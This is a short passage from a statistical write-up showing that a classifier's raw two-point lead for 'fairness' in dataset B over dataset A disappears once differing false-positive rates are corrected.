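In the raw counts, fairness is two points more common in B. The corrected difference is −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +0.6, which rules out the two-point lead but leaves unclear which dataset has more. The lead appeared because the classifier produces twice as many false positives in B, as the last row shows. An auditor who had labelled only dataset A and used its error rates for both would have estimated the prevalence in B at 6.0%, more than double the corrected figure.
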